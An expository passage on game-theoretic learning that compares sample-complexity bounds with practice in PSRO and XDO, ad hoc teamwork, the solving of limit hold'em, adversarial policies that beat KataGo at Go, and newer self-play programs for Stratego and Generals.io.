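PSRO can also be slow on game trees because each player mixes complete plans. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two tables of rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 chooses a table, Player 2 sees the choice, and they play a single round there. Player 1 has six plans, such as "go to table 1 and play rock". Player 2 must plan a move for each table, so has 3 × 3 = 9 plans.

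McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO on this game 150 times with exact best responses, starting from random policies. Before it stopped, PSRO had added all six of player 1's plans in every run and all nine of player 2's plans in 122 runs. With ten tables, player 2 would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans.

Their alternative, Extensive-Form Double Oracle (XDO), lets players mix at each information set. The small game contains every action that any collected policy takes there, so players can combine parts of different policies. Player 2 can then play well at ten tables with only three plans: rock at every table, paper at every table, and scissors at every table.

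In every round of XDO except the last, at least one player adds an action that was missing at some information set. McAleer and colleagues use this to show that the number of rounds is at most the number of information sets, counting the game's endings. In games like the one with many tables, the number of rounds depends only on the number of actions at each table. On Leduc poker, XDO reached an approximate equilibrium in about a tenth as many rounds as PSRO.

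Each round of XDO takes more work, because the small game is a game tree and can grow until it is as large as the original. Solving the whole game from the start would then be faster. XDO saves work mainly in games whose equilibria use few of the available actions. The bound also doesn't help in the bigger-number game, where a player who remembers their own digits has 2^k − 1 information sets, more than a million for k = 20.

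### Partners with their own conventions

Cooperating with new partners poses a different difficulty from facing new opponents, because partners may rely on conventions that a newcomer can't work out from the rules of the game. When a phone call drops, two people can reconnect if one calls and the other waits, but nothing in the situation determines who should call.

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies how much a newcomer must observe before it can join a population. Two players repeat a normal-form game for T rounds, and each has a private type that determines its payoffs. The newcomer has records of members of the population playing with each other, including their types, and then plays with a member. It aims to keep this partner's payoff close to what the partner would get at a good equilibrium.

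Suppose the members begin with a handshake of k rounds, in which they use their moves to signal their types to each other. With N actions per player, there are N^(2k) possible handshakes. A newcomer that hasn't seen the right one can only guess its own k moves, and succeeds with probability 1/N^k. If all handshakes are equally common, the records must contain about (1 − δ)·N^(2k) different handshakes to keep the chance of failure below δ. With five actions and five rounds, there are 9,765,625 possible handshakes. To fail at most one time in ten, a newcomer must have seen nearly 8.8 million of them, which typically takes about 22 million episodes.

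The loss from a failed handshake depends on the population. If members can react to a mistake in any way, they may punish the newcomer for the rest of the game. Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek showed in 2022 that the resulting average regret can be close to 1/2 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In such a population, the newcomer must copy a member without any mistakes.

Loftin and colleagues therefore assume that members are also consistent, meaning that they have low regret against any partner. Nguyen-Tang and Arora use the term differently. The newcomer can do well if members are consistent and also cooperate well with each other early in the game. Consistency alone is not enough, because members may have settled on outcomes that are poor for everyone, and even unlimited records of those outcomes may not show how to reach good ones.

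The newcomer copies a member for the first t rounds, then switches to a fixed mixed strategy against which the partner's best reply gives about the same payoff as those rounds did. A partner with low regret must come close to that payoff. The newcomer's records then need to cover only the first t rounds, so the number of episodes that suffices grows like N^(2(t+1)) instead of exponentially in T. With N = 2 actions and t = 5, this factor is 4,096, compared with about 6 × 10⁶⁰ for copying 100 rounds.

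The saving depends on how small t can be. Members must average nearly their equilibrium payoff over the first t rounds, including the handshake. If they earn nothing during a two-round handshake and 1 in every later round, they need t = 20 to average within 0.1 of their equilibrium payoff, and the factor is 2^42, or about 4 trillion. This factor is an upper bound, and a newcomer may need far fewer records if members follow a simple pattern after the handshake.

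A learner without records of the population can train with partners that resemble it. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, choose the mixture of training partners that is worst for the learner, and train the learner against that mixture. They then ask what this guarantees with new partners. Let the distance between two partners be the largest difference between their action probabilities in any state, added up over actions. If every new partner is within ε of some training partner, the learner's worst payoff over an episode of T steps falls by at most

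ε · T² · r / 2,

where r is the largest reward in a step. With rewards of at most 1, losing no more than 1 point over 100 steps requires ε = 0.0002. Covering every possible partner to this accuracy takes an enormous number of training partners. If a partner chooses between two actions in each of ten states, at least 5,000¹⁰, or about 10³⁷, are necessary. The guarantee is useful only if real partners vary much less than that. It also doesn't extend to average payoffs, because all the new partners could resemble the worst one in training.

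Villin and colleagues tested the method on a two-player cooking game where players score by delivering soups. They generated the training and test partners by the same procedure, using different random seeds. The table gives average and worst scores over partners. "Even mixture" means training with all training partners equally often.

| Training method | Training partners, average | Training partners, worst | New partners, average | New partners, worst |
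|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case mixture | 267 | 225 | 196 | 66 |
| Even mixture | 210 | 97 | 151 | 34 |
| Self-play only | 125 | 16 | 117 | 7 |

Worst-case training also did best with new partners, but its worst score fell from 225 with the training partners to 66 with the new ones. The ten training partners evidently didn't cover the range of partners the same procedure could produce with another seed. The experiment had only one training population and one test population, so it doesn't show how much this drop would vary between populations.

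Training for the worst case can also leave a learner unprepared for other partners. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, the worst partner is one that always defects. The mixture concentrated on this partner, so the learner rarely met one that cooperated. It learned to defect, and Villin and colleagues report that it had not learned how to respond to cooperation. Its worst score with new partners was 3.00, the most anyone can get from a partner that always defects. That was the best worst score among the methods they compared, but they point out that another policy could match it and do better with everyone else.

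*ROTATE* (2025) keeps adding partners during training, much as double oracle adds opponents. A generator searches for competent partners with whom the learner does much worse than a suitable teammate would, and the learner then trains with them. The method gives no bound on the number of partners needed, and the learner can pick up only the conventions that the generator produces. If a population's handshake is an arbitrary code of five moves, each chosen from five actions, a generated partner that picks its code at random has a 1 in 3,125 chance of using the same one.

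## How the bounds compare with agents trained in practice

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at poker, Go and Stratego, games so large that no learner could collect as many samples as the tabular bounds require. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because a lower bound proves only that some game in a class is hard, and the programs often had information that the theorems assume the learner lacks. Similarly, an opponent who reliably beats a strong program exposes a weakness in that program but doesn't show that the game is hard to learn.

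### What the formula gives for poker

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player poker game with four rounds of betting and fixed bet sizes. Each player holds two private cards, and five public cards appear during the hand. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts the game's information sets. In the last round, a player can see 56,189,515,200 combinations of private and public cards, and 5,670 betting histories lead to a decision, which gives about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. The earlier rounds add only a quarter of one per cent. Most information sets offer two or three actions, and the total number of actions over both players' information sets, XA + YB, is 8.3 × 10¹⁴.

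Many of these situations are equivalent because swapping hearts and spades throughout a hand changes nothing. There are 24 ways to relabel the four suits, and merging the equivalent situations reduces the total by a factor of 23, to 3.6 × 10¹³.

The rate of (XA + YB)/ε² episodes from Bai and colleagues assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. A player can win or lose up to 24 big blinds in a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets), so payoffs span 48 big blinds and must be rescaled. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A professional hopes to win about 50 mbb per hand from a weaker player, and 1 mbb per hand is a common standard for calling this game solved. The table ignores constants, logarithms and powers of the game's length.

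| Accuracy | ε | Hands needed | Hands needed after merging suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mbb | 0.001 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 mbb | 0.00002 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 × 10²² |

A simulator that played a million hands a second would take about a million years to reach the smallest of these figures.

### How researchers solved it anyway

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a strategy called Cepheus with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb. Computing it took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and 1,579 passes over the whole game tree with CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. At this accuracy, the formula gives 2.3 billion hands for each action at each information set.

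The main reason for the difference is that the researchers knew the rules. In each pass, CFR+ calculates the exact average result of every action from the card probabilities and the players' current strategies, without playing any hands, so it has no sampling noise. The lower bound applies to learners who see only the results of the hands they play, so Cepheus doesn't test it.

Cepheus does show how pessimistic another kind of worst-case theorem can be. The standard guarantee for counterfactual regret minimisation bounds the error after T passes by roughly the number of information sets divided by √T, in units of the payoff range. After 1,579 passes over this game, the bound is still more than 10¹¹ times the range, so it is uninformative. The guarantee also covers only the average of the strategies from all passes, which Bowling and colleagues discarded after finding that it was more exploitable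 than the latest strategies. They know that Cepheus is nearly unbeatable because they calculated the best response to it.

Earlier poker programs solved a simplified game, or abstraction, that treated similar hands as the same hand. By 2012, the largest such game had 3.8 × 10¹⁰ information sets, about 1/360 as many as the full game has after merging suits. This reduction alone wouldn't have made the game learnable from play. Assuming the same average number of actions per information set, the formula still gives about 9 × 10¹⁶ hands for 50 mbb, or nearly 2,900 years at a million hands a second.

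Abstraction also weakens a solver's guarantees. It was fundamental to Libratus and Pluribus, the superhuman programs for no-limit poker, where players choose the size of their bets. Zhang and Sandholm point out that the abstraction techniques used in practice come with no bound on exploitability in the real game, and that the methods with such a bound don't scale to games as large as no-limit poker.

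### Tens or hundreds of rounds

Zhang and Sandholm report that double oracle usually runs for tens or hundreds of rounds, and that this is enough for strong play even in games too large to write out in full. Researchers have applied versions of the algorithm to StarCraft and to Barrage Stratego, a smaller form of Stratego.

The exponential worst case doesn't appear in practice partly because practitioners accept less exact equilibria. In the string-guessing game, double oracle is slow only if the players want a nearly exact equilibrium. Player 1 adds a string that player 2 doesn't have, and player 2 adds the same string in the next round. After 2t rounds, both have the same t strings. If player 1 mixes them equally, player 2 guesses right one time in t. The gap after a hundred rounds is therefore about 0.02, whether the string has 20 digits or 2,000.

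Learning is also easier when an equilibrium uses few of the available actions. McAleer and colleagues tested XDO on a version of Leduc poker in which every call, fold and bet appears several times under different names. These copies enlarge the game tree without adding new ways to play, and XDO did much better than PSRO and counterfactual regret minimisation. This fits XDO's better bound on the number of rounds.

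The rounds that practitioners report differ from the rounds in the lower bound, however, because their best responses are only approximate. If training misses a winning reply, the algorithm can stop while the players are still far from equilibrium. Fast progress to strong play shows that these games differ from the bigger-number game when the goal is to beat good players, but it doesn't show that the final gap to equilibrium is small.

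### Poker programs with small losses and large weaknesses

Limit hold'em is one of the few large games in which researchers can measure this gap exactly. Since 2011, they have been able to calculate how much a perfect opponent would win from a given program. Bowling and colleagues compare this figure with what each program lost in two million hands against Cepheus.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
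|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Polaris narrowly won a match against professional players in 2008, but a perfect opponent could have won 235 mbb a hand from it, nearly a third of the 750 mbb that a player loses by folding every hand. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better than its predecessor against Cepheus, although its exploitability had risen by two thirds. Hyperborean's designers had solved the abstract game in separate fragments, which allowed a finer abstraction but lost the theoretical guarantee.

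CFR-BR used the same abstract game as Hyperborean 2011 and lost about as much to Cepheus, but was only a third as exploitable. Its algorithm looked for the abstract strategy with the lowest exploitability in the real game. So Hyperborean 2011 was exploitable partly because of what its designers optimised, not only because of the size of the game or the coarseness of the abstraction.

Detecting a weakness from match results also takes many hands, just as detecting a biased coin takes many flips. One hand's result has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so a match of 100,000 hands measures a player's average only to within 31 mbb. Detecting a loss of 8 mbb takes about 1.5 million hands. The 1/ε² in the bounds is thus a practical problem in poker, even for someone who only wants to compare two finished programs.

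The same noise can affect extra training during play. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) starts from a strategy learned in advance and trains it further at every decision. Its experiments include Leduc and Goofspiel.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* tests several methods, including the resolving gadget, which lets the opponent decline the new subgame for a fixed payoff. In exact calculations, this option keeps the gadget from making a strategy more exploitable. In the paper's experiments, though, the gadget seemed to raise exploitability slightly when the starting strategy was already strong, even with longer training. The training had to estimate the value of declining, the hidden information and the results of play from samples. This illustrates the bounds, since the samples must be more accurate to improve a strategy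 that is closer to equilibrium, but it doesn't test them.

### An attack on superhuman Go programs

Nobody can calculate a program's exact exploitability in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² positions, but an opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing itself, using more than 15,000 GPU-days.

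The attackers' program, or adversary, started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network, which required querying the network but not seeing its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

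The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. After KataGo was barred from passing too early, the first adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

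They repeated the attack against the repaired program, using 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. The adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting well beyond human strength. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

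These win rates can be converted into exploitability, the measure used in the theorems. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours, equilibrium play gives each side an average of 0.5. An opponent that wins 97 per cent of games against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5, even though KataGo could beat any human professional.

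The adversary was weak at Go in general and lost to amateurs. Without further training, it also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

Because KataGo was frozen, the adversary faced a single-agent problem and needed to find only one weakness. To have no weakness, KataGo would have needed good replies to everything an opponent could do, but in self-play it mostly saw positions that arise when both sides play like KataGo. A certificate covers every deviation by one player as well as equilibrium play.

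People easily learn to avoid the trap in the ring positions once someone explains it, so these positions don't take many samples to learn. The lower bounds hold for every learner, however it uses its data, so they can't explain a weakness that people fix after a few examples. KataGo's trouble came from which positions it trained on and how it generalised from them.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

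In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08 per cent of its self-play games. The new versions learned to beat the original adversary almost every time. The adversary then trained for another 1,155 GPU-days and won 47 per cent of games against a new version searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further and tried two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, they ran nine rounds of alternating training, in which an adversary learned to beat the current program and the program then learned to beat that adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

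| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | new trick, not using rings | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More adversarial positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
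| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, trained afresh | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, trained afresh | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The new trick in the first row took 6 per cent as much compute as the defender's training. A new adversary trained after the nine rounds took less than 5 per cent, and the adversary from the last round took 26 per cent.

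The defences helped. The program that went through nine rounds beat all the earlier adversaries, and the newly trained adversary stopped improving at a 4 per cent win rate when the defender searched 4,096 positions. But most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. The program had to learn each variation separately, although they look nearly the same to a person and one defence works against all of them.

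The nine rounds resemble double oracle, with a trained adversary in place of an exact best response, though double oracle usually takes tens or hundreds of rounds. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might find and remove such weaknesses automatically, and Wang and colleagues think that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might take too much compute to be practical. The experiments leave both possibilities open, because they show only that three particular defences failed at the scale tested. A lower bound would have to cover every defence.

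### Newer self-play programs

Since then, the compute and data needed for superhuman play have fallen. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduces Ataraxos, the first program to reach superhuman level at Stratego, a board game in which players can't see what the opponent's pieces are. Stratego's game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times as large as that of Go. Ataraxos learned by self-play, searched during games, and used orders of magnitude less compute and data than earlier attempts. It beat the most decorated human player by a wide margin.

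*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The program trained for seven days on four GPUs, using plain self-play with a reward only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

The Generals.io simulator produces about 40 million frames a second on one GPU, so all four GPUs running it for the whole week would have produced about 10¹⁴ frames. Even if every frame were a complete game, that would be enough to search only about 46 two-way choices in a game with a secret sequence of moves and no signal until the end. A game of Generals.io involves far more choices than that. The program succeeded because a slightly better strategy wins slightly more often, so the learner could improve gradually. This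 has limited bearing on the bounds, since it shows that Generals.io is not a game where a learner must search blindly for good play.

Beating strong human players doesn't show that either program is close to equilibrium. Polaris and KataGo also did so, and researchers found their weaknesses only by calculating or training an opponent to expose them. Zhang and Sandholm note that the usual guarantees for learning by sampling give no useful bound until the learner has visited at least as many information sets as the game contains, which is impossible in Stratego.

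### Opponents and partners not met in training

Cepheus is the best evidence that a near-equilibrium strategy is safe against unfamiliar opponents in a two-player zero-sum game. Visitors to a website played 3.6 million hands against it under 39,564 usernames. Cepheus won an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) a hand, although many visitors were probably weak and most never finished a 100-hand match. For a fairer test, Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands by their results on half of those hands, then measured their losses on the other half. The bottom fifth lost 225 mbb a hand and the top fifth lost 87.

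Cepheus had never trained against its human opponents, but it didn't need to. Its exploitability of 0.986 mbb limits what any opponent can win on average, including one who knows its strategy. KataGo had no such guarantee and lost to an unfamiliar style of play.

An equilibrium gives no such protection in cooperative games. McAleer and colleagues note that self-play often finds an approximate equilibrium in these games, but the agents can be brittle with partners they haven't trained with. Villin and colleagues measured an example in a cooking game, where scores dropped with new partners.

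That drop doesn't test the exponential bound on learning a population's handshakes, because the partners formed their habits while trying to cook soup, not by settling on arbitrary codes. A test would need populations that had each settled on such codes separately, and would count how many records of a population's play a newcomer needs before it can join in.
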